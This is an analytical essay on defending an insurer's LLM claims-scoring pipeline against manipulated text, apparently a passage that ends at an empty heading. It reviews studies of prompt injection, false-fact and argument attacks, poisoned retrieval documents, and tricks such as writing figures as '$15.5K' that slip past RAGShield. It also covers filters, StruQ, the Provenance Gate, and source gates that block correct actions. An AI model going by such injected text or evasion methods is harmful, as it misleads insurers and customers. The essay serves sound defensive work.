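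The adaptive agent received the opposite lie, that it owned none of a stock, so it bought again after every purchase. Its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% because the stock's price went up, but the largest share of its money held in any one stock also rose, from 39% to 63%. Profit is therefore a poor measure of whether tampering worked, as it was in Wang and Saxena's replay of false news.

In another test, the researchers took over the service that supplied prices and social media posts. The service falsely reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60%, and the adaptive agent spent most of its cash on them. When the false prices recovered the next day, the agent sold everything. A day later, it treated the nine Apple shares it had sold as still its own, and did nothing. This shows how false data can lead to further errors, but one example doesn't establish how often this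 happens.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the procedural agent resists false news better but depends heavily on correct records of its own state. The 61% loss is good evidence for its dependence on correct records. The evidence that it resists false news better is weaker because the false-news results include no run in which the procedural agent received genuine news, so the 5.83% has no suitable baseline. The smaller changes, such as the fall from 0.91% to 0.57%, could also be chance, since the results cover one month and don't show the spread across repeated runs.

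An attacker who can edit prompts or position files has already broken in or works for the company. These tests measure how much damage he could do from there, not how easily an outsider could get that access. To catch false holdings, the trader could compare what the agent reads with the exchange's own record before each order. That record stayed correct throughout the experiment, so the comparison would have exposed the tampering, although Yan and colleagues didn't test it. This check wouldn't catch a false news report, because the agent would have read the report exactly as someone posted it, so that attack needs a different defence.

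The two attackers are harder to distinguish when an adapter is a language model. If the insurer uses one to extract dates from invoices, an instruction in an invoice might make it record the wrong date. The claimant would then control an adapter without breaking in. Dong and colleagues raise this possibility, but they replaced the adapters' outputs directly, so their experiments don't show how often such an instruction would work.

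## Filtering text by content or by source

An insurer can screen outside text in two ways before it affects a decision. A content filter checks what the text contains, while a source gate checks who wrote it and lets only text from authorised sources change a decision.

### The case for a general filter

The argument for relying on a guardrail has two premises:

1. Text that attacks a pipeline contains instructions to the model or harmful content.
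2. A filter recognises such text.

Text that passes a content filter is safe to use if malicious text can be recognized from its content and the filter catches it. The first assumption is reasonable for a chatbot, because an attacker there usually wants the model to write something forbidden or do something its user never asked for. It fails in a scoring pipeline, where an attacker can change the score with bare numbers, plausible false facts or arguments that add no facts.

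A filter on the model's output can check only a number, and a manipulated `fraud_risk` of 22 is identical to the correct score for many honest claims. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Floats*, show that text filters can also miss content carried in numeric fields of the input.

A false statement that the plumber has admitted misdating his invoice contains no instruction and nothing offensive. To reject it, a filter would need information about what the plumber really said. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* likewise says that catching well-developed attacks on AI agents is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

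Some filters are designed to let through text that contains false data but no instructions. The guardrail in *MAS-Guard* (2026) is instructed to block text that acts as a live instruction to the assistant, and to distinguish it from ordinary source material, such as an invoice with a false date.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested filters for harmful content on requests to write misinformation. Newer filters caught more of these requests than older ones but still missed many, partly because the false claims often didn't fit any of the filters' categories of harm. A false statement in a claim file is probably harder to catch, since it contains no request to write anything.

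A filter can detect even less in an argument that adds no facts, because nothing in it is false. Hu and colleagues found that flawed arguments flipped 77.2% of Jev's correct decisions. In 17 cases, the argument contained words that a simple filter for commands would match. Without those cases the rate was 77.6%, so hidden commands don't explain the result.

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran a commercial filter on their arguments. The closest evidence comes from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), which tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on pairs of businesslike emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claimed an authorisation the user had never given. Prompt Guard 2 distinguished these emails from the others with an AUC of 59%, where guessing gives 50%.

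The second premise is also doubtful when an attack does contain an instruction. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven filters on 504 sentences written for legal contracts, varying the wording separately from what the sentence would do. Seven filters gave a lower risk score when an instruction was addressed to an AI system instead of to "you", although there is rarely an honest reason for a contract to address one. One filter reacted to a standard legal opening, "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof", almost as strongly as to the best-known attack phrase, which matters to anyone who handles insurance policies.

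### What filters still catch

Filters are still worth running because they take little compute. Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, far fewer than a model that scores claims. *RAISED* (2026) describes a setup in which Prompt Guard 2 checks each new piece of text that a tool returns. If the safety score is below 0.5, the program replaces the whole piece with a notice that an injection was removed.

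At the insurer, such a filter would mainly catch people who copy a well-known attack phrase into an invoice. This is useful because direct commands were the strongest attacks on Jev in Hu and colleagues' benchmark. A true match is also good evidence of fraud, since an honest plumber has no reason to write instructions to a scoring model.

The insurer shouldn't copy the step that deletes flagged text, though. If the program removes a suspicious invoice and scores the rest of the file, the model has less evidence of fraud. Sending the claim to a handler avoids this, and the handler can also notice when the filter has only flagged a legal phrase.

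### Separating instructions from data

Prompt defences don't try to detect an attack. They add text or markings to the request to show the model how it should treat outside text. Wang and colleagues tested four of them:

- An instruction defence tells the model that outside comments are unverified opinions and must not change its answer.
- Delimiting encloses the comments in markers and tells the model to obey nothing between them.
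- Datamarking replaces every space in the comments with an unusual character, so that the marking runs through the whole text and not just around its edges.
- A sandwich defence repeats the task after the comments.

All four depend on the model to respect the distinction. Older research tried to train the distinction into the model. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to an old weakness of the telephone network, which carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices. A caller could get free calls by playing the right tone into the handset. Engineers fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

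StruQ does something similar for a language model. Software separates the developer's prompt from the outside data with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that could imitate those tokens. Chen and colleagues then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data. The target answers always followed the developer's prompt, not the extra instruction.

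The StruQ experiments tested whether injected text could make the models print a particular word. Without a defence, the strongest handwritten attack succeeded 96% of the time. With StruQ, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and the models' answers were about as good as before. But an attack that optimised its text using the model's gradients still succeeded 58% of the time on the Llama model, down from 97% without the defence.

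Chen and colleagues also tried defences that need no training against the strongest handwritten attack.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Delimiters around the data | 85% |
| A warning before the data | 83% |
| An example of a correctly handled attack | 48% |
| The task repeated after the data | 39% |
| StruQ | 0% |

Later work shows the same pattern of large gains against familiar attacks and smaller gains against new ones. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that Meta-SecAlign-70B, a later model trained on the same principle, reduced the success rate of direct injected instructions from 18.7% to 0%. Instructions that took effect only after a later, harmless message from the user still succeeded in 11.8% of cases. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could get past both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign-70B.

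The training data may be part of the reason. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), both methods learned from handwritten or template-generated injections. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links this kind of training to shortcuts that also cause false refusals and worse results on harmless inputs.

Better training would solve at most part of the insurer's problem. Customers can't retrain a hosted model such as Jev. More importantly, these methods teach a model to ignore commands in its data, but a false fact or an argument isn't a command. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still treat the plumber's supposed admission as evidence. *Heads of Security* (2026), which enforces the separation by changing how a model distributes its attention, acknowledges that its method doesn't decide which sources to trust.

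### Testing the defences against arguments

Wang and colleagues tested the prompt defences on Jev with LEVER, their attack using outside comments that contain no new facts. They also tested a confidence gate and a filter. The gate carried out confident answers and sent the rest to a person. The filter asked Jev whether any comment reinterpreted the rule behind the question, and discarded the comments if the answer was yes.

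In the first test, the researchers replayed 75 sets of comments that had worked against undefended Jev. In the second, they reran the whole attack on about 60 questions so it could adapt to each defence.

| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Successful attacks without the defence → with it, after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 41 of 75 (55%) | 20 → 14 |
| Delimiting | 43 of 75 (57%) | 20 → 14 |
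| Datamarking | 37 of 75 (49%) | 21 → 16 |
| Sandwich | 31 of 75 (41%) | 21 → 13 |
| Confidence gate | 48 of 75 (64%) | 21 → 13 |
| Discarding comments that reinterpret the rule | 49 of 75 (65%) | 21 → 8 |

The replay figures overstate how well most of the defences work, because the attacker wrote those comments for a pipeline without a defence. When the attacker could adapt to the defences, the prompt defences and the confidence gate stopped only 24% to 38% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Every defence still reduced the number of successes by more than chance readily explains, so any of them is better than none. The prompt defences also had little effect on accuracy. Jev answered 219 of 300 questions correctly without comments or defences, and between 214 and 220 with a prompt defence.

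The ranking of the prompt defences isn't reliable. Repeating the task after the data was the best defence that required no training in Chen and colleagues' test, but it blocked the fewest replayed attacks on Jev. The two tests used different models and attacks, but the ranking also changed between models within Wang and colleagues' tests. The instruction defence blocked 55% of replayed attacks on Jev but only 2 of 57 on strands, a small open model. Datamarking was the best prompt defence on three of the five open models and the worst on another.

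A content filter designed for this attack discards comments that reinterpret the rule, and it did best of the six. It flagged 46 of the 51 replayed comments that argued about the criterion. But when the attack could adapt, six of the attack's eight remaining successes used other kinds of argument. The filter also can't distinguish a dishonest interpretation from an honest one, and the researchers didn't measure how many helpful comments it would discard.

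### Why confidence isn't enough

The confidence gate in this test sent a Choice or Score answer to a person if its confidence was below 0.8, and a yes/no answer if its probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. Such a gate stops only attacks that leave the model's answer uncertain.

The gate also sent 56 of Jev's 216 correct decisions (26%) to a person when there was no attack. At that rate, the insurer's gate would send handlers 1,560 of the 6,000 claims that would otherwise qualify for automatic payment.

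Hu and colleagues tested the same 0.8 threshold with their own attacks, using only questions that Jev had previously answered correctly and confidently. Under attack, 58.7% of the answers passed the gate, and 23.5% of those were wrong, so 13.8% of attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action. The other 41.3% of answers went to a person, so the attacks also created a lot of work. Without an attack, 99.4% of the answers passed. This is consistent with the 26% in Wang and colleagues' test because Hu and colleagues had already excluded the questions on which Jev was unsure.

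Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the share of passing answers that were wrong to 7.9%, but only 37.7% of answers then passed. The results also depended on the attack. When the attacker used a flawed argument, 81.6% of the answers that passed the 0.8 gate were wrong, and for one kind of injected command the figure was 98.1%.

### The Provenance Gate

Wang and colleagues' own defence, the Provenance Gate, runs the model without the comments and uses the resulting decision, rather than assessing the comments themselves.

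Let $s_0$ be the record of the case, $A$ the text added by authorised sources and $U$ the text added by everybody else. The gate works with three decisions on the same question:

| Decision | Text the model reads |
|---|---|
| $d_b$, before any additions | $s_0$ |
| $d_n$, with all additions | $s_0$, $A$ and $U$ |
| $d_T$, the trusted decision | $s_0$ and $A$ |

The gate normally returns $d_T$. If $d_n$ differs from $d_T$, the outside text must have caused the difference, so the gate holds that change and reports it. The application already has $d_b$ and $d_n$, so the gate needs at most one extra request. Without an authorised addition, $d_T$ equals $d_b$ and the gate needs no extra request.

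In the burst-pipe case, the record gives a `fraud_risk` of 61, and a contractor's comment lowers it to 22. No authorised text was added, so the gate keeps the first decision and the claim goes to a handler.

A gate could save computation by finding $d_T$ only when the final decision differs from the first one, but it would miss cases where outside text cancels out a genuine change. Suppose another claim scores 20 at first, so the insurer would pay it. An authorised inspector then reports that the floor is dry, which raises the score to 70, and a contractor's comment lowers it to 25. The insurer would pay both before and after these additions, so this gate would not compute $d_T$. The Provenance Gate computes the score without the comment, which is 70, so the insurer doesn't pay.

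Authorised text can also exceed its author's authority. An inspector may supply facts about the floor but may not redefine fraud. When authorised text changes the decision, the gate checks the model's answer to a second question about whether any addition reinterprets the rule. The case goes to a person unless the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5. A case also goes to a person if the trusted answer lies exactly on a decision boundary.

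### The guarantee and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues prove that the gate's output depends on the record, the authorised text and the question, but not on the outside text. The gate chooses its output using $d_b$, $d_T$ and the answer about the rule. The model produces $d_b$ from $s_0$ alone and the other two from $s_0$ and $A$. If an attacker replaces $U$ with any other text, all three stay the same, and so does the output. The only decision that can change is $d_n$, which affects only whether the gate reports an attempt.

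The proof also shows that the insurer would get the same decisions if it never gave the model the outside comments. But the gate also detects when a comment would have changed the decision, which may reveal an attack or a useful correction.

The guarantee assumes that every piece of text has the correct source label and that the model always gives the same answer to the same request. The second assumption is only approximately true of Jev. If the program requested a new trusted decision every time a comment arrived, somebody could keep posting comments until a borderline claim passed by luck. The insurer can prevent this by storing the trusted decision until the record or the authorised text changes, as long as it checks that the stored decision belongs to the current version of the file.

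The gate blocked all 75 replayed attacks on Jev. It held 74 of the changes and sent the other to a person because the original answer lay on a boundary. It also blocked all 225 attacks on the five other models. These results confirm that the program works as designed but add little evidence beyond the proof, since the attacker's text never reached the request that determined the output.

The researchers learned more from testing whether authorised facts could still change a decision. They made one authorised change of fact to each of their 18 records with rule-based answers. The gate held back none of these changes on Jev, but on kev-0.8B, the smallest model, it wrongly held back or escalated 45.5% because the model mistook new facts for changes to the rule. The set is small, but the result suggests that using a weak model behind this gate would create many unnecessary reviews.

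The guarantee does not cover accuracy. If the model misjudges the record on its own, the gate returns the mistake. With kev-0.8B, no unauthorised text got past the gate in this test, but only 70.3% of the final decisions were correct.

### What the gate blocks and what it lets through

Text that an attacker inserts into the record passes the gate, because the gate treats the record as trusted. JevOut's added sentences work this way. The contractor's argument could also pass if the insurer's adapter used a language model to summarise the whole file before scoring it. The summary might include the argument without his name, leaving no label for the gate to check. The insurer must therefore label each piece of text when it arrives and keep the labels through every later step. It must also protect its authorised accounts, since the gate would accept text from an intruder who used the inspector's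 login.

The gate also holds back true comments. Suppose a neighbour writes that the customer's floor was already ruined last year. If the record alone supports payment, the insurer pays, even though the comment might have exposed a fraud. An authorised reviewer could add the facts to the record, but someone has to check them first. The insurer's reviewer could use the gate's reports as a list of comments to check, because they cover only those that would have changed a decision.

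Another option is a one-way rule, under which the insurer would pay only if the model would approve the claim both with and without the outside comments. The neighbour's comment could then send the claim to a handler, but no outside comment could cause a payment. However, the rule gives up part of the guarantee, because a malicious neighbour could delay honest claims. It also doesn't help an honest customer when a true comment supports her claim.

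### A source gate that blocked good decisions

Wu, Chang and Yan (2026), in *Poisoned into Action*, tested a source gate that similarly requires agreement and counted the correct actions it prevented. They used Jev in two simulated workflows. In one, Jev decided whether to send a document, send a redacted version, or refuse. In the other, it decided whether to close a security incident, queue it for investigation, or escalate it as urgent. A program carried out each decision in a test environment, and a separate program checked the result. The researchers ran each of the 20 tasks three times under every condition.

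The attacker could add documents to the reference collection that the pipeline searches for evidence. Her documents gave a false meaning for a code that appeared in the case. In one condition, a single false document reached Jev in all 60 runs and caused five security violations, each of which left an urgent incident in the ordinary queue. In another, she added a second document meant to help retrieval, but the false text reached Jev in only 57 runs and caused one violation.

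The gate first lists the low-trust sources whose documents are among the retrieved evidence. For each one, it removes all of that source's documents from the collection, retrieves evidence again and asks Jev again. If $S$ is the set of those sources, $a_0$ the original action and $a_s$ the action without source $s$, the original gate allows the action only if

$$|S| > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad a_s = a_0 \ \text{ for every } s \in S$$

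and all the answers are valid. Otherwise nothing happens. The Provenance Gate, by contrast, returns the decision the model makes without the outside text.

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on clean inputs and on the attack with two documents.

| Condition | Correct actions | Wrong actions | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no gate | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, original gate | 44 | 0 | 16 |
| Clean, repaired gate | 56 | 0 | 4 |
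| Attack, no gate | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack, original gate | 49 | 0 | 11 |
| Attack, repaired gate | 49 | 0 | 11 |

The original gate prevented the one violation, but it also blocked ten correct actions under attack and sixteen on clean inputs. Twelve of the sixteen were blocked because of a design mistake. The gate required $|S| > 0$, so it refused when the evidence contained no low-trust source to remove. The repair allows the action when the list of sources shows that no low-trust source is present. It restored all twelve actions without further requests to Jev.

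Four correct clean actions remained blocked. If the insurer's gate blocked payments at that rate, it would send a handler 400 of every 6,000 claims that qualified for automatic payment. The estimate is rough because the four runs come from a small set of artificial tasks.

The test provides much more evidence about how often the gate blocks correct actions than about how well it protects, because there was only one wrong action to prevent. The researchers didn't apply the gate to the single-document attack, which had caused five wrong actions. A simple confidence threshold also stopped the one wrong action. When set to allow 44 of the 60 clean actions, as the original gate did, the threshold kept 46 correct actions under attack, compared with the gate's 49. Wu and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the clean scores and don't claim that either method is better.

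Blocking an action can also cause harm. The study didn't count a blocked escalation as a violation, but a real security team would care if an urgent incident had to wait for a person. For the insurer, the comparable harm is that an honest customer with a ruined floor has to wait for her money.

The same study suggests how serious a wrong source label could be. Jev took no wrong action in 60 runs when the researchers put the false meaning directly into an added document, but took the wrong action in all 60 runs when they put it into the developer's instructions. Thirty of those wrong actions were security violations. The two requests also differed in format and amount of evidence, so the difference isn't due to authority alone.

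### When the outside text is what the model judges

A source gate can remove a comment about an essay, but it has to let the essay through because that is what the model grades, even though the student who wrote it wants a high grade. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the essay is the record $s_0$, so anything the student hides in it passes the gate. The same problem affects résumés, research papers, and the Jev guardrail in Agentgateway, which rated a jailbreak as less serious after Hu and colleagues inserted an argument into the jailbreak message. The whole message came from one untrusted user, so a source check couldn't separate the argument from the request.

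Training a model to separate instructions from data helps with part of this problem. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that rates résumés from 1 to 10 and an applicant who adds a line telling it to print 10. A model trained with StruQ should ignore that line but still read the rest of the résumé, including a false claim of five years' experience with Java, because the résumé is the data it must assess.

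Sometimes the pipeline can remove the parts of a text that don't affect what it measures. If a grader only needs to know what a student's program does, software can delete the comments and rename the variables before the model reads it. This would remove two places where Sahoo and colleagues hid text from the compiler, though it wouldn't work if the grade also depends on clear comments. An employer can confirm a degree with the university and give the model the confirmed fact instead of the applicant's statement. Little of an essay can be removed or replaced in these ways, because the grade depends on its wording and arguments.

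The insurer's claims fall between these cases. The customer's description is outside text, but the insurer needs it to know what she is claiming. The insurer could use the description only to establish what she says happened, and let only checked evidence lower the `fraud_risk`. A plumber's invoice would count after somebody had confirmed it with the plumber, and a photograph would count after an inspector had seen the floor. This would stop most attacks that work through the customer's words, but the insurer would have to check evidence for nearly every claim, and the pipeline was meant to pay small claims within minutes.

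## Checking the number and limiting what it can do

Some false text will get past any filter, and a source gate has to let through the documents the model has to judge. So the insurer also needs defences that still work when the model returns a wrong number. It can compare the number with something the attacker didn't write, and it can limit how much money a wrong number releases.

### Recomputing and comparing

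Code can check `estimated_loss` more easily than `fraud_risk`, because a loss consists of items with prices. The insurer can ask the model for the lines of the plumber's invoice instead of a total, then calculate the total in code.

| Line | Quantity | Unit price | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 8 hours | $95 | $760 |
| Floorboards | 20 m² | $50 | $1,000 |
| Pipe repair and drying | 1 | $1,640 | $1,640 |
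| Total, added by code | | | $3,400 |

If the invoice shows a total of $4,400, the two totals don't match and the claim goes to a handler. This catches a false total but not inflated prices, because an invoice with inflated prices can still add up. To catch those, the insurer can compare each unit price with its past invoices. If floorboards normally cost $40 to $70 per square metre, a price of $150 fails the check. A fraudster who raises the true price from $50 to $70 still passes and gains $400 on 20 square metres, but the check limits how much more he can gain.

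Fields can also contradict each other or the insurer's records. A claim for 20 square metres of boards in a kitchen that the policy lists as 12 square metres needs an explanation.

No register contains the correct `fraud_risk`, so code can only check whether the score fits the known facts. The insurer could send any claim whose invoice predates the leak to a handler, whatever the score. In the burst-pipe example, an instruction, a false admission by the plumber or a clever argument about dates would then make no difference, because the code compares two dates and ignores the comments. An honest customer whose plumber wrote the wrong date would also have to wait for the handler.

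### RAGShield

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes an automatic comparison for government services that answer questions about taxes and benefits. These services use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds relevant passages and a language model answers from them. The attacker is an insider who changes one figure in an official document, for example by raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. A source gate would accept the altered document because it comes from an authorised account.

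Many defences for RAG look for passages with unusual embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about. Changing a figure hardly changes the topic, so it hardly changes the embedding. Patil compared 174 pairs of original and altered passages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Raising one deduction by $50,000 left the similarity at 0.9998. With one of the two embedding models, changes of less than 1% and changes of more than 100% both moved the similarity by 0.0011 on average.

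Patil also offers a proof. If an embedding is the average of the vectors for $n$ tokens, and a new figure changes $t$ of those vectors by at most $B$ each, the average moves by at most

$$\frac{t}{n}\,B$$

however many dollars the figure changes by. The proof assumes that the other tokens' vectors stay the same. That isn't true of the models he tested, where each token's vector also depends on the surrounding text. The measurements are therefore better evidence for the blind spot than the proof.

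RAGShield finds dollar amounts and percentages with fixed text patterns and links each one to what it measures, such as the standard deduction for a single person. It looks up the same item in a registry built from other documents. If those documents give $15,000, it flags a figure of $15,500 and gives the model a passage with the $15,000 figure. It also checks the timing of changes against a calendar. The IRS, the US tax authority, announces new amounts in October or November, so a change in May would be suspicious.

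| Test documents | Altered figures | Missed by embedding-only detection | Missed by RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real IRS publications | 430 | 81.6% | 0% |
| Synthetic collection | 100 | 79% | 0% |

On the synthetic collection, comparing the figures was enough to catch all 100 without the calendar or the embeddings.

The 0% on real documents applies only to figures that the registry could check. Patil attacked only the 86 of the registry's 199 distinct items that appeared in at least two passages. The other 113 had no second passage to contradict a false figure. The test of false alarms is also weak, because it used 100 passages that contained no government figures. Tax publications include worked examples with their own amounts, and a check like this might flag some of those amounts as altered.

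Patil also tested the whole path from question to answer, but only with eight questions and TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Without the defence, the model repeated the false figure every time. With the defence, seven answers were correct, and the eighth failed because the software treated $185.00 and $185 as different. The test shows that the parts can work together, but eight questions are too few to estimate how often they would fail in use.

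An attacker who knew how the extraction worked did much better and got past the check in 43 of 139 tests. Spelling out the number worked in 3 of 3 tests, writing it in the form "$15.5K" in 24 of 24, and giving it as a percentage of the previous year's amount in 16 of 16. Four other tricks, including replacing digits with similar-looking characters, failed in all 96 tests. In every successful attack, the extractor missed the figure, so the comparison never took place.

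Patil argues that these formats also make the model less likely to repeat the false figure. This may be true of "103.3% of the prior year amount", but most current models can easily read "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars". The insurer can avoid much of the problem by checking the model's output instead of the invoice, because the schema requires digits in `estimated_loss` even if the plumber wrote the amount in words.

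The method needs several sources that publish the same value. The insurer has such sources for floorboard prices, but only the plumber knows what he charged this customer, so somebody has to ask him, using a phone number from a trade register rather than the one on the invoice.

### Combining sources

When several sources give different values, the way the insurer combines them determines how much one forgery can change the result. If four estimates of a repair are $100 and somebody forges the fifth as $1,000, the mean is $280 but the median is still $100. A larger forgery would raise the mean further but not the median.

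Because honest estimates usually differ, a forged estimate can move the median a little. In this table, the attacker replaces the lowest estimates with $1,000.

| Estimates | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 284 | 110 |
| 1,000, 1,000, 100, 110, 120 | 466 | 120 |
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 110, 120 | 646 | 1,000 |

The median stays within the range of the honest estimates until the attacker controls three of the five. With fewer, he can still move it from 100 to 120, which might be enough to cross a threshold. RAGShield also needs a majority of honest sources. Its detection rate fell from 83.3% with a clean registry to 45.8% when Patil poisoned all three sources in the registry. The clean-registry figure is hard to reconcile with the perfect results in his main tests.

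Using the median also discards a correct estimate when the others are wrong. Four estimates might come from price lists for ordinary boards, while the fifth comes from an inspector who saw that the floor was oak. If the estimates differ widely, the insurer should send the claim to a handler instead of relying on the median.

A majority is useful only if the sources can fail separately. If each of five sources independently has a 20% chance of being fooled, at least three are fooled only 5.8% of the time. But if the sources are five models reading the same forged invoice, a convincing forgery may fool all of them, and the risk stays near 20%. Using models from different companies helps against text that exploits one model's quirks, but it helps less against a false fact that none of the models can check, as with the debating trading agents.

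Patil treats sources as independent if they publish a figure through different channels, even when one office determined it. This protects against someone who alters one copy, but it can't correct an error in the original. Five websites that copy one price list should count as a single source. The insurer would do better to use its own past invoices, a price database it pays for and a quote from a contractor it selects, because the claimant can't write any of these.

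### Limiting the payment

The insurer already has a cap of $5,000 per claim, but the original rule applies it to the model's estimate. If the payment software pays the amount on the invoice, it could pay $40,000 on a claim estimated at $3,400. The cap has to apply to the amount paid.

Even then, a cap per claim doesn't limit the total, because a fraudster can file more claims. Suppose the insurer's 10,000 claims arrive over 20 working days. That makes 500 a day, of which 300 normally qualify for automatic payment. At $2,000 each, these payments total $600,000 a day. The insurer could limit automatic payments to $750,000 a day and send any further claims to handlers.

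Let $N$ be the largest number of automatic payments in a day, $c$ the cap per claim, $B$ the daily limit, $D$ the number of days until the insurer notices an attack, and $h$ the number of days it holds each payment before sending it. If the insurer can cancel payments during the hold, its loss $L$ satisfies

$$L \leq \max(D-h,\,0)\times\min(Nc,\,B)$$

With 300 payments of at most $5,000, $Nc$ is $1.5 million, so the daily limit of $750,000 is the tighter bound. If the insurer takes three days to notice the attack and holds no payments, it can lose up to $2.25 million. With a two-day hold, it can lose up to $750,000.

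This is the worst case, in which every automatic payment is fraudulent. If honest customers receive their normal $600,000 a day, fraudsters can take at most $150,000. They could take more by filing early each morning, which would push some honest claims over the daily limit and send them to handlers.

The bound holds only if the attacker can't change the limits or the running total. The program should calculate the total from the insurer's payment records, not from a field that the model fills in. It should also add each payment to the total when it approves the claim. Otherwise, two claims that arrive together could both use the last $5,000.

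An attacker can split a large claim to stay under the cap. A customer with $12,000 of false damage might claim $4,000 for the floor, $4,000 for the cabinets and $4,000 for the ceiling. The insurer can add up all automatic payments for the same policy, address or bank account over the past 90 days and apply the $5,000 cap to the total. This won't catch a group that uses different names, homes and accounts, but it makes the fraud more expensive to organise. It also means an honest customer with two leaks in one winter will have to wait for a handler.

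The insurer can also send a claim to a handler if its score falls by more than 20 points, as when new text lowers it from 61 to 22. The program must compare each new score with the first one, since an attacker could otherwise lower the score in steps of 15. Genuine photographs that lower the score by more than 20 points would also trigger this rule, and the rule does not catch text that was in the file from the start.

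### Review without a blocked queue

Human review of scores near a threshold helps most when software decides the cases on both sides. A lender might have software reject applicants who score below 60 and accept those above 70, and have a person decide the rest. If the insurer also sent claims scoring 20 to 29 to a handler, it would only be lowering its threshold to 20.

A quicker check would make the band more useful. An employee could phone the plumber for claims that score from 20 to 29 and send a claim to a handler only if the plumber's account doesn't match the invoice. If 8% of the 500 daily claims fall in this band, that means 40 calls a day, which take more than three hours at five minutes each. The calls would catch many cases where text has lowered a score from 34 to 29, but none where it has lowered a score from 61 to 6, because 6 is below the band. A confidence gate likewise misses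 manipulated answers that look certain.

The insurer can look for those by reviewing a random 5% of automatic payments, about 15 a day, during the two-day hold. If 10 fraudulent payments go through each day and handlers recognise any fraud they review, the insurer has a 40% chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 92% chance within five days.

Every rule that sends claims to human handlers also gives an attacker a way to overload them. Suppose the handlers can review 250 claims a day and normally receive 200. If an attacker sends them another 150 a day, the queue grows by 100 a day and reaches 500 after a five-day working week. An honest customer then waits two extra days. The greater danger is that the insurer clears the backlog by paying every claim older than a week, because the attacker can then get money just by waiting.

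A claim should therefore never become payable just because nobody has reviewed it. The insurer can also limit the number of open claims per customer and review the largest amounts first. The Provenance Gate also helps, because it prevents outsiders' comments from putting other customers' claims in the queue.

### Two legal models

US law requires stockbrokers to put limits on orders before they reach the market. The SEC, the US securities markets regulator, introduced Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or give their customers that access. Its requirements, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), have close parallels in the claims pipeline.

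| What a broker's controls must do | Equivalent for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the customer or the broker | A limit per policy and a daily limit |
| Reject orders outside set limits on price or size, singly or over a short period | A cap per claim, price ranges and a 90-day total |
| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | A search for earlier claims on the same floor |
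| Give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | A live record of approved payments |

The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It may hand some checks for compliance with other rules, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies. The rule gives no dollar amounts, so each broker must set limits appropriate for its business.

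Such limits work whether a bad order comes from a typing mistake, a software bug or a manipulated model. A limit based on the broker's own records could have stopped the trading agent that kept selling because of false reports about its holdings. But the rule is meant to limit the broker's financial exposure, so a bad trade of ordinary size can pass. The agent that read false good news stayed within its buying power, and a simple buying-power check would have accepted its orders.

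Rule 15c3-5 is still in force. In June 2026, the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposed repealing Rule 611, which is meant to prevent trades at worse prices than another market displays. The proposal would also end an exemption from most of Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that route orders for an exchange to comply with Rule 611. This change, which Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) describes as a conforming amendment, leaves the limits on orders unchanged. The comment period ended on 17 August. Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reports that an SEC official expects the repeal in the first quarter of 2027.

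The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems but does not limit the size of their actions. Its *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which the article suggests achieving through backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist unauthorised attempts to change their outputs, including inputs designed to make a model produce errors.

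Article 15 covers some attacks more clearly than others. A hidden instruction that changes a credit score is clearly an input designed to cause a mistake. A false fact is a harder case, because the model's output may be reasonable given the text it received. A regulator could still argue that the system as a whole should have checked the fact. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses the legal and technical difficulties of putting these duties into practice.

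A company that reports success against a single attack may overstate how robust its model is. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of conventional credit-scoring model on data from the lender Lending Club, then attacked them through fields that an applicant can change. Training against one attack protected the models well against closely related attacks but much less against random corruption of the data. Training on a mixture gave the most balanced protection.

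The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and the selection of job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims for a ruined kitchen floor, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the burst-pipe pipeline. The insurer could still use the article as a checklist.

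### The claims pipeline redesigned

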